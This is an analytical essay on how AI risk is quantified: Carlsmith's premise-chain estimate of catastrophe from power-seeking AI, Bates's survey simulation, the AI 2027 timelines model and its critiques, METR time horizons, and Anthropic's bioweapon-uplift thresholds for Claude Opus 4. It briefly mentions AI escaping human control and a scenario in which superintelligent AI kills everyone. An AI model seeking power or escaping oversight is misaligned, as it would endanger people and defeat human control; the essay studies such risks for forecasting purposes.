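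The short version includes scenarios that the long one leaves out. In the long version, premises 2 and 3 together have a probability of 80% × 40%, or 32%. The short version drops the premise about incentives and gives 35%. The extra three points cover worlds where people build dangerous systems without any strong incentive, perhaps out of curiosity. Carlsmith therefore treats his 5% as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

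He also has a fair reply to the critics. Forecasting the outcome in one step can hide how many things have to happen, and some outcomes do depend on many conditions. Merging steps until the number looks right doesn't improve the estimate.

A more serious difficulty is that people may not update each probability enough when they assume the earlier premises are true. In an invented example, AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of three premises has an 80% chance of being true if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Considered separately, each premise has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 12.5%. But if the first premise is true, AI is probably hard to control, which raises the probability of the second premise to 68%. If that is true as well, the probability of the third rises to 76%. The correct product is 26%, about twice as high.

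Grossi (2025) makes a similar point in *What are the odds?* about another model, in which disaster happens only if several layers of protection all fail. He argues that even someone who knows nothing about the layers should put the chance of disaster higher than it first appears, because of how the layers relate to one another.

A forecaster can also multiply the probabilities of the conditions for survival, rather than those for catastrophe. Soares thinks many things have to go right for humanity to survive. If there were six and a forecaster gave each a 61% chance, survival would have a 5% chance and catastrophe 95%. A forecaster with consistent probabilities would get the same answer from both lists, but one who habitually answered 61% would not. Choosing a list means assuming something about what happens by default. Carlsmith's list will seem natural to people who expect society to muddle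 through, as it has with earlier dangers, while people who think a single reckless developer could ruin everything will prefer Soares's.

### Bates's simulation

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates made the opposite complaint, that multiplying single numbers makes the risk look too large. The paper was an entry in a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a charity that estimated the risk at 15% if advanced AI arrived.

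His method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. The paradox is that reasonable-looking estimates imply many alien civilizations in our galaxy, yet astronomers have found none. The usual estimate multiplies several very uncertain factors, such as the share of planets on which life begins. The paper's toy example has nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor to 0.1 gives 100 civilizations among 100 billion stars, and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. If a computer instead draws each factor at random from its range, the average is still 100, but about 21% of the simulated galaxies are empty, so finding no aliens looks much less surprising.

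Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. His questions followed Carlsmith's premises, except that he assumed AI would be invented and added a question to separate AI that escapes control from AI that people misuse. For each question, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplied the six answers together, and repeated the whole process 5,000 times.

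| Way of summarizing the survey | Risk |
|---|---|
| Multiply the average answer to each question | 18.7% |
| Arithmetic mean of the 5,000 results | about 9.7% |
| Median of the 5,000 results | just under 3% |
| Geometric mean of the 5,000 results, calculated on odds | 1.6% |

About half the results were below 3%, while 5% of them were 50% or higher. Because no probability exceeds 100%, one low answer keeps the product low however high the others are. Bates concluded that the risk is probably below 3%, and gave 1.6% as his best estimate.

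The first part of that conclusion describes the simulation correctly, but the second doesn't follow, as *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* explains. If two steps are each equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance, their product is 1% in a quarter of cases, 9% in half and 81% in the remaining quarter. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same as 50% times 50%. Someone who doesn't know which case is real should put the probability of catastrophe at 25%, since that is how often it would happen over many such worlds.

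The mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means. Adding uncertainty around those means lowers the median of the product without reducing the overall risk. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* demonstrates this with Carlsmith's numbers. As the uncertainty around each premise grows, the median falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moves. If we instead multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for survival, the same uncertainty raises the median chance of catastrophe. In the two-step example, the median becomes 91% and the mean 75%.

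The Fermi case differs from Carlsmith's model because the question there was how likely the number of civilizations was to be zero, which depends directly on how often the product is very small. In Carlsmith's model, the product is already the probability that people want.

The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from two choices about averaging, not from a discovery about AI. Bates got 18.7% by averaging the answers to each question with a method that gives extra influence to people who are almost certain. With ordinary averages, the product is 9.7%, the same as the simulation's mean. The rest of the fall, from 9.7% to 1.6%, comes from summarizing the 5,000 results by their geometric mean.

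Drawing the six answers from six different people can also understate the mean. Suppose one respondent gives 90% for every step and another gives 20%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 53% and 0.006%, which average 27%. Mixing their answers at random gives a mean of only 2.8%, because most draws combine one person's pessimism with the other's optimism. Bates had warned that the method was "incredibly brittle" when answers are correlated. After readers pressed the point, he multiplied each respondent's own answers together, which raised the mean to 17.3% but the geometric mean only to 2.3%. He thought the correlation was too small to overturn his argument, which is reasonable for the geometric mean but not for the mean, which almost doubled.

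Bates also defended the distribution as a guide to action, arguing that if the risk is either tiny or enormous, governments should find out which before paying for a compromise that suits neither case. That is a good argument for research, but his "worlds" are random mixtures of 42 people's opinions. Although half of the mixtures give a risk below 3%, that does not mean half of the possible futures are safe.

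### Changing the form of the model

Bates thought that forecasters spent too much effort refining probabilities and too little on the form of their models. In his first essay, he merged several of Carlsmith's premises, leaving four. This removed the most extreme low results, because six low draws in a row were no longer possible, but it hardly changed the geometric mean.

Bates later built a model that added time. Carlsmith's chain treats the difficulty of making AI safe as fixed, and the order of events makes no difference. In Bates's model, an AI catastrophe, a lasting solution to the safety problem and unrelated disasters all take time to happen, and whichever happens first determines the outcome. He kept the average probabilities from his survey and drew the dates at random from the respondents' answers. The median respondent expected a catastrophe in the mid-2050s and a solution in 2060,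 but about one in five expected the solution first.

This change lowered the risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%. Part of that drop isn't an improvement, because in some runs a nuclear war or a permanent dictatorship happened first. Bates admits that his version treats safety as a single discovery that removes all danger, which is probably wrong. Still, nobody could have found this effect by varying Carlsmith's six probabilities, because the order of events isn't among the inputs.

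Other changes to the model's structure could raise the estimate. Bates worried that the model includes only one AI, so that containing it ends the danger. If ten systems each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises partly address this because they cover the combined effects of all deployed systems, but forecasters may not have kept all those systems in mind when they chose their numbers.

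### How the wording of a question changes the answer

Surveys of larger and more representative groups have a related weakness. In late 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart.

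The questions about extinction produced a smaller oddity. One group gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Another group gave a median probability of 10% that this would happen because humans could not control AI. The second probability cannot logically be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes.

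Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. Respondents also favor round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The means, 16.2% and 19.4%, differed much less, but newspapers usually quote the median. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question, so a journalist could truthfully report that either a majority or a minority of AI researchers held this view.

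### Should governments use these probabilities?

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the risk of human extinction above 10%, which started a public argument. Carlsmith's revised estimate is similar in size, but it also includes futures in which people survive but lose power, and it covers only power-seeking AI before 2070.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued that governments should not base policy on such numbers. A probability can come from similar past events, as in car insurance, or from a well-tested theory, as with asteroid impacts. Neither is available for AI extinction, so estimates rest on personal judgment. Using forecasters with good records on elections or wars doesn't solve the problem, because those records are weak evidence of skill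 at predicting very rare events.

The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, shows why. It squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance and a forecaster says 1%, the penalty when nothing happens is 0.0001. The forecaster has exaggerated the risk ten-thousandfold, but ordinary errors on other questions will easily hide so small a penalty.

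Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would impose real burdens on particular companies and users to guard against a speculative danger. They do not object to academic forecasting or to private companies using the results.

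In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median among superforecasters, who were chosen for their accuracy on shorter-term questions, was 0.38%. The two groups discussed their reasons and agreed on many predictions about AI progress, but the gap persisted.

Like Murray and colleagues, Carlsmith thought a number was more useful than a phrase such as "significant risk". He also observed that our actions amount to bets about the future even when nobody states the odds. A government that permits open release also relies on a belief about the danger, and reasonable people reject that belief too. This weakens the political argument but doesn't make any particular estimate more reliable.

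A decision about safety spending may not need a precise probability. Suppose a safety program costs $100 billion and would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth. Counting only the 330 million people in the United States, at $10 million per life, the program is worthwhile if the risk exceeds about 0.03%. Carlsmith's 5%, Bates's 1.6% and the superforecasters' 0.38% all justify the program, and only an estimate close to Thorstad's 0.00002% would justify rejecting it. Bates reaches a similar view from health economics, arguing that it hardly matters whether the risk is 1% or 10% while cheap and useful measures remain undone.

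The weak point of that calculation is the assumption that a safety program would reduce the risk by a tenth. Nobody has measured the reduction, and some measures could increase the risk, for instance by concentrating advanced AI in a few hands. If the true reduction were one part in 10,000, the break-even risk would rise to 30%, and the program would not break even under nearly every estimate in the debate.

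## The AI 2027 timeline model and its assumed acceleration

The forecast behind *AI 2027* looked far less subjective than Carlsmith's six probabilities because it extrapolated a measured trend in thousands of simulations. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) tried to predict when an AI company would first have a *superhuman coder*. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 copies of this system for each of its research engineers, and each copy would work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. In the scenario, such systems arrive in early 2027 and speed up AI research until AI is superintelligent. In one of the two endings, the superintelligent AI kills everyone.

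The simpler of the two models gave a median arrival date of August 2027 with Lifland's inputs. One of those inputs was an assumption that each doubling of AI's abilities might take 10% less time than the one before. Nobody had measured that 10%, yet it sets a latest possible arrival date that most of the other inputs cannot change.

### What METR measures

The trend came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. An AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

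METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable human time and uses an estimate. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

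Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These imply a *b* of about 0.8, so the curve gives GPT-5 about a one in four chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. The people who attempt them have little background on the project, like new hires. Most real jobs are messier, so METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a professional's daily work.

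### The inputs

Lifland and Jurkovic used the 80% horizon. They gave all task lengths in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year, although Lifland only stated this explicitly in an update a month later. Ranges in the table are 80% intervals.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes, fixed | METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judged, after looking at several trends |
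| Finishing line, Jurkovic | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Judged |
| Finishing line, Lifland | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | Judged |
| Chance that growth accelerates | 40% (Jurkovic), 45% (Lifland) | Judged |
| Acceleration, if it happens | 10% per doubling, fixed | Judged |

The model sets a threshold for the time horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Lifland thought the threshold would be about six months for real work, but he raised it twentyfold, to ten years, to allow for METR's tasks being easier than real ones.

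The doubling time is based on more data, but estimates varied by source and period. In METR's data, it was 7 months over 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 on, with few data points in the later period. Another coding benchmark gave 2.5 months. The forecasters weighed these estimates and chose 4.5 months.

The full model also adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better systems than they release. In every run, research also speeds up as AI improves, so progress accelerates somewhat even in the runs labelled "exponential".

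### Why the curve reaches infinity

The write-up described the accelerating curve in words. titotal turned the description into an equation. Let *T* be the first doubling time and *a* the acceleration rate, here 0.1. The first doubling takes *T*, the second *T*(1 − *a*), the third *T*(1 − *a*)², and so on. The time for *n* doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

time = (T / a) × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)

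As *n* grows, (1 − *a*)ⁿ shrinks toward zero and the total approaches *T*/*a*. With *T* = 4.5 months and *a* = 10%, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Counting from the start of April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2028. That date doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the target horizon, because neither appears in *T*/*a*.

We can also write the horizon itself as a function of the months since the start:

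horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − months / 45)^(−6.58)

After month 45, the number in brackets is negative and the formula returns a complex number, which can't be a task length. titotal noted that the curve could still be useful over a short period, but he wanted a good reason for choosing it.

Jurkovic's finishing line is 250 hours, which takes 10.0 doublings from 15 minutes. Lifland's is 20,000 hours, or 16.3 doublings. Leaving out the research speedup and the smaller adjustments, the arrival times are:

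| Acceleration rate | Jurkovic's line | Lifland's line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 months (December 2028) | 73 months (May 2031) | 28 months |
| 5% | 36 months (April 2028) | 51 months (June 2029) | 15 months |
| 10% | 29 months (September 2027) | 37 months (April 2028) | 8 months |

The two forecasters disagreed by a factor of 80 about how capable a superhuman coder has to be. Under steady growth, that disagreement shifts the forecast date by more than two years. At 10% acceleration, it shifts the date by eight months, so two people who require very different levels of capability will appear to agree about the date.

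### A start of 15 nanoseconds

A Reddit user, mambo-12345, lowered the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. titotal reported this test in June 2025 and used the equation to explain the result. The lower start requires 36 extra doublings. At 10% acceleration, these delay Jurkovic's date by only 15 months and Lifland's by eight, because all the doublings together can take no more than 45 months. With no acceleration, the extra doublings would add more than 13 years.

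titotal also objected to the fixed start, because METR's graph showed error bars on it, and to the fixed 10%, which he said the authors hadn't explained. He did find something close to an explanation in a graph elsewhere in *AI 2027*. It suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each step is roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about 0.5. So the number matches an intuition, though titotal doubted the intuition, since AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long tasks.

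The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, defends the curve in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It says the doubling speed depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. If the doubling time is to reach 4.5 months just as the horizon reaches 15 minutes, we calculate that an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon needs 16 years for its first doubling, and the horizon becomes infinite after about 163 years.

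That is a good answer to the nanosecond test, which changed only one of two linked inputs, although the original code did not link them. The answer also confirms titotal's main point, because in practice forecasters know the current doubling time at least roughly. Once they have set it at 4.5 months, the 10% determines when the curve reaches infinity.

Lifland gave two reasons for expecting acceleration. The first was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if anyone can build one with a finite amount of computing, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The second was that long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which an AI can reuse, whereas short tasks depend on many separate pieces of knowledge.

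The first argument depends on measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. If difficulty were measured on an intrinsic scale instead, some tasks would always be out of reach. Even if the argument is correct, it shows only that growth accelerates eventually, not that acceleration has begun or that the rate is 10%.

Lifland later tried to estimate the rate from his own experience of coding, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks gave about 7% per doubling, and comparing weeks with years gave about 30%. In the April 2025 formula, the time horizon becomes infinite after 64 months at the first rate and after 15 months at the second. He called this weak evidence, but said there was little other evidence available.

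### Changing one input at a time

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input and holds the others at their central values. The next table does this for Lifland's line, first with 10% acceleration and then with none. We chose the ranges for the start and the acceleration rate ourselves, because the forecasters didn't give any.

| Input moved | Range | Arrival at 10% (months) | Arrival at 0% (months) |
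|---|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 30 to 7.5 minutes | 36 to 38 | 69 to 78 |
| Finishing line | 1 month to 1,200 years | 28 to 41 | 42 to 104 |
| First doubling time | 2.5 to 9 months | 21 to 74 | 41 to 147 |
| Acceleration rate | 20% to 0 | 22 to 73 | – |

A short calculation shows that the fixed 10% moved the answer about as much as the forecasters' whole range of doubling times, and that fixing the start did little harm.

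The same method gives the break-even acceleration rate, the lowest rate at which a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027, 33 months after the start. This rate is 12% on Lifland's line and 7% on Jurkovic's. Nobody in the debate had evidence that could distinguish between the two rates.

Varying one input at a time can hide how much an input matters, as the two right-hand columns show. At 10% acceleration, varying the finishing line across its very wide range moves the date by 13 months. With no acceleration, the same range moves it by more than five years. An analyst who tested only around the central values would have concluded that it hardly matters how good a superhuman coder must be.

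### Sobol indices

*Variance-based* methods move all the inputs together and then divide up the spread in the result. The usual measures take their name from the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol. For a result *Y* and an input *X*, the *first-order index* is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

To calculate it, hold *X* at one value and average the result over all the other inputs. Do the same for each value of *X*, and see how much those averages vary compared with the result as a whole. The *total index* also counts the input's interactions with the others:

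S_total = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] / Var(Y)

This is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew everything except *X*.

Eight runs of the formula are enough for an example. Let the first doubling time be either 3.5 or 7 months, METR's two trends. Let the acceleration rate be 0 or 10%, and use the two forecasters' finishing lines. If every combination is equally likely, the arrival times in months are:

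| First doubling time | 0%, Jurkovic | 0%, Lifland | 10%, Jurkovic | 10%, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 35 | 57 | 23 | 29 |
| 7 months | 70 | 114 | 46 | 57 |

The variance of the eight results is 741. The top row averages 35.8 and the bottom row 71.7, and the variance of those two averages is 321. The first-order index of the doubling time is therefore 321/741, or 0.43. The other indices follow in the same way:

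| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling time | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Acceleration rate | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Finishing line | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.89. The remaining 11% of the variance comes from interactions. For example, the finishing line matters more when growth is steady. The same principle applies to a larger model, but estimating its indices takes thousands of random draws.

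Running this analysis on the original code would have given a misleading result. The starting horizon and the 10% were fixed, and an input that never varies contributes no variance, so both would have scored exactly zero. The choice between accelerating and steady growth would have shown up, because the code drew it at random. A reviewer has to find the fixed numbers and give them ranges before the indices can measure their influence.

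The indices also depend on the input ranges, which are usually judgments themselves. The standard formulas assume that the inputs are independent, but the AI Futures Project says that the start and the doubling time are not independent.

### Swapping the curve

Neither method tests the formula, but titotal did by fitting two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fitted closely. The *AI 2027* curve, with an acceleration rate of 8.4%, reached an infinite horizon by 2030. The other, which he named "quadexp", gave a horizon of a few months for 2030.

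He then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data points to trust:

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's line | Reaches Lifland's line |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating by 20% per doubling | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* curve with research speedup | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
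| Steady growth at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of them. The AI Futures Project liked this part of his critique and wrote that it would have been at home on its own blog.

METR fits a plain exponential, which it found described the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. This doesn't rule out the *AI 2027* curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. A simple hyperbola also reaches infinity at a fixed date, but each of its doublings takes half as long as the last. It is the same formula with *a* at 50% instead of 10%.

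A curve's form can also be tested by extending it into the past. titotal did this with the research speedup and found that it implied AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up the software side of that progress by 3 to 30%. The AI Futures Project traced most of this mismatch to a bug. If AI multiplied the speed of research by 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the multiplier halfway through should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. Fixing the bug moved the median arrival date by about nine months and made the accelerating curve match past horizons much better. The project said the better match was luck, because it hadn't checked the model against the past before publishing.

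### The corrections and the defence

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after comments from another critic, Peter Johnson. The revision moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns in research, moved the median by 13 months. Lifland also gave the acceleration rate a range, which moved the median by only one month.

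That small shift doesn't show that the rate is unimportant. If a range extends about equally above and below the old value, the early and late arrivals roughly balance, so the median barely changes even if the input strongly affects each run. To measure an input's influence, an analyst has to look at how the result changes with the input.

After all the corrections that titotal and Johnson prompted, the median date for a superhuman coder was November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 had fallen from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid each critic $500. It agreed that the model had contained outright errors but disagreed that it was "bad", and pointed out that 30% is still a serious possibility.

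The project also defended its approach more generally, saying that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Like Carlsmith, it argued that people bet on the future even when they name no odds, as when they decide whether to go to law school. It compared its work to war games about Taiwan, which help armies prepare although nobody expects a war to follow the script.

This is a good argument for building and publishing the model, but a weaker defence of how the model looked to readers. On that point, titotal had the better case. The graph the team circulated was labelled as making each doubling 15% easier, while the model used 10%. At 15%, the formula reaches infinity in 30 months instead of 45. Lifland confirmed that the model hadn't produced the graph and, after checking it against real runs, agreed that it wasn't representative. In December 2025 the authors added a notice that the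 forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The tables had listed those judgments from the start, but readers who saw only the graph could not have known about them.

The authors also said they preferred their second model, in which the acceleration rate matters less. It stops the horizon calculation at a lower level and then adds estimates of how long AI will need to get past other obstacles, such as working without feedback. Lifland's median estimate for that obstacle is 6 months, with a range from 0.8 to 45. The second model replaces one influential judgment with several smaller ones. It still depends heavily on the research speedup, and titotal found that removing the speedup delayed Lifland's median forecast by four years.

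### How the forecast compares with what happened

The circulated graph soon proved inaccurate. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that it showed an 80% horizon of about four hours at the end of 2025, although GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. The formula was more accurate than the graph, since with 10% acceleration and no research speedup it gives 29 minutes for the month of GPT-5's release and 65 minutes for the end of the year.

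Growth then stayed fast. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

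In November 2026 METR published results from a new set of tasks that included much longer ones. The full title of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

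If a week, or 40 hours, is the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of that, the 80% horizon is about eight hours. The different versions of the model give these values for the same date:

| Version | 80% horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Steady growth, doubling every 7 months | 1.7 hours |
| Steady growth, doubling every 4.5 months | 5 hours |
| 10% acceleration, no research speedup | 11 hours |
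| 10% acceleration with the original research speedup, Jurkovic's inputs | more than 250 hours |
| METR's measurement, converted | about 8 hours |

The most aggressive version's prediction was too high by a factor of more than 30. METR's long-run trend gave a prediction that was too low, so Lifland and Jurkovic were right to give weight to the faster recent pace. The measurement falls between the predictions for steady growth and 10% acceleration, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish between them. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, the true value here could be anywhere from 3.5 to 18 hours.

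The average doubling time also doesn't show whether growth is accelerating. The 10% curve implies an average of 3.6 months between April 2025 and November 2026, the same as the reported trend, but steady growth at that pace would give the same average. Later data could distinguish the two, because if the 10% curve is right, the doubling time should already have fallen to about 2.5 months and should be under two months by the middle of 2027. Under steady growth, it would stay at 3.6 months.

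The doubling time was more stable in ErnestScribbler's check, changing by less than 10% in every variation he tried. The choice of tasks can affect it more. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Under steady growth, that revision alone would mean reaching Lifland's threshold 18 months sooner.

The unit of measurement may create some of the apparent acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily. Going from three to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons would rise quickly through the range below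 30 minutes even if AI were improving at a constant rate, and this may account for some of the speedup that the forecasters noticed in 2024. It can't account for all of it, since growth has stayed fast well beyond 30 minutes.

A longer horizon on checkable tasks also doesn't show that AI is equally close to doing a researcher's job. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Lifland's ten-year threshold was meant to allow for this kind of gap, but nobody knows whether ten years is the right figure.

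### The later models

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both original models in December 2025. It ties the horizon to *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, instead of to calendar time. It moved the median date for full coding automation three to five years later, mainly because it better models AI's effect on research. It still includes an acceleration rate, with a median of 8% per doubling.

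Three months later, in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their milestone was now an *automated coder*, an AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of METR's new data. He had also lowered the time horizon required for the milestone from three years to one, based on his favorable impression of Claude Opus 4.6 rather than a measurement. At a four-month doubling time, the second change moves the date about six months earlier.

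By August the team wanted an alternative to time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) named two "huge weaknesses" in using them. It is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about whether horizon growth accelerates. The arrival-time table above varies these two judgments. The team began to rely instead on how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, and on revenue.

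The speedup had looked like the weakest part of the scenario. In the authors' own grading, discussed on the blog Second Thoughts, it had reached only 17% of the predicted level, while revenue had reached 80%. Then in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

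Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned this a probability below 4%. The authors now all expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. If they are right, the uncorrected April 2025 model will have come closer to the actual date than the improved versions that followed. That would be poor evidence for the original model, because its early date came partly from a bug and its most aggressive curve had already failed.

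The new forecast also depends heavily on a number set by judgment. METR said it would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If we attribute 80% of the speedup to AI by raising the pace to the power 0.8, the central estimate falls from 2 to 1.7, and the range becomes 1.2 to 2.4. At the low end, AI's contribution in November would be no larger than the 1.2 the authors tried for May.

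## Anthropic's biological uplift threshold for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how strongly to guard its new model, Claude Opus 4, against people who might use it to build biological weapons. Unlike the *AI 2027* forecasters, it could run an experiment. People who had the model scored 2.53 times as high on a planning task as people who didn't. The company compared this measured ratio with two thresholds, 2.8 and 5, which came from a risk analysis whose inputs it did not publish alongside them.

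Anthropic's policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic's earlier models had needed only ASL-2. The policy required ASL-3, which added stronger protection against misuse and theft, once a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons of mass destruction.

### The trial and its two thresholds

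Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety document for Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, describes the trial in about a page. Groups of eight to ten outside contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric.

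| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

All the participants, including those with Opus 4, made errors that the graders counted as critical failures.

According to Anthropic's "threat analysis", an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 or more would add significantly to it. The company also wrote that it wasn't sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates relied on "a probabilistic model". The card gives none of that model's inputs, such as how many attackers it assumes, how often they succeed and how many people they kill. It also doesn't state how much risk the company would accept. Anthropic keeps some of its weapons-related thresholds and results secret because they are sensitive, though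 it shows the complete assessment to the outside partners who test its models.

Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed such tests for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and could not tell where the two thresholds came from. They accepted that some secrecy is justified, since a published rubric might help an attacker. But they thought this risk couldn't explain every omission, such as the missing range of possible scores.

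That range matters because the control group averaged 25%. If the rubric stops at 100%, the uplift in this trial could not have exceeded 4, so no model, however dangerous, could have reached the upper threshold of 5. That would have been possible only if the control group had averaged 20% or less.

The card also states the upper threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg guessed that it means the gain in score divided by the assisted score. This would make it the same as the fivefold threshold, since (5 − 1)/5 is 0.8. If it means the difference between the two scores, the assisted group would have needed 105%. The lower threshold, unlike the upper one, was reachable, since it corresponded to an average of 70%, seven points above the Opus 4 group's average.

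### The two judgments inside the ratio

Like the break-even uplift in the toy model of annual harm, such a threshold is a limit divided by the harm without AI. Let *B* be the baseline risk, meaning the expected yearly harm without the model, and let *T* be the most harm the company would tolerate. A model with uplift *u* raises the harm to *u* × *B*, so in the simplest case the threshold is

u* = T / B

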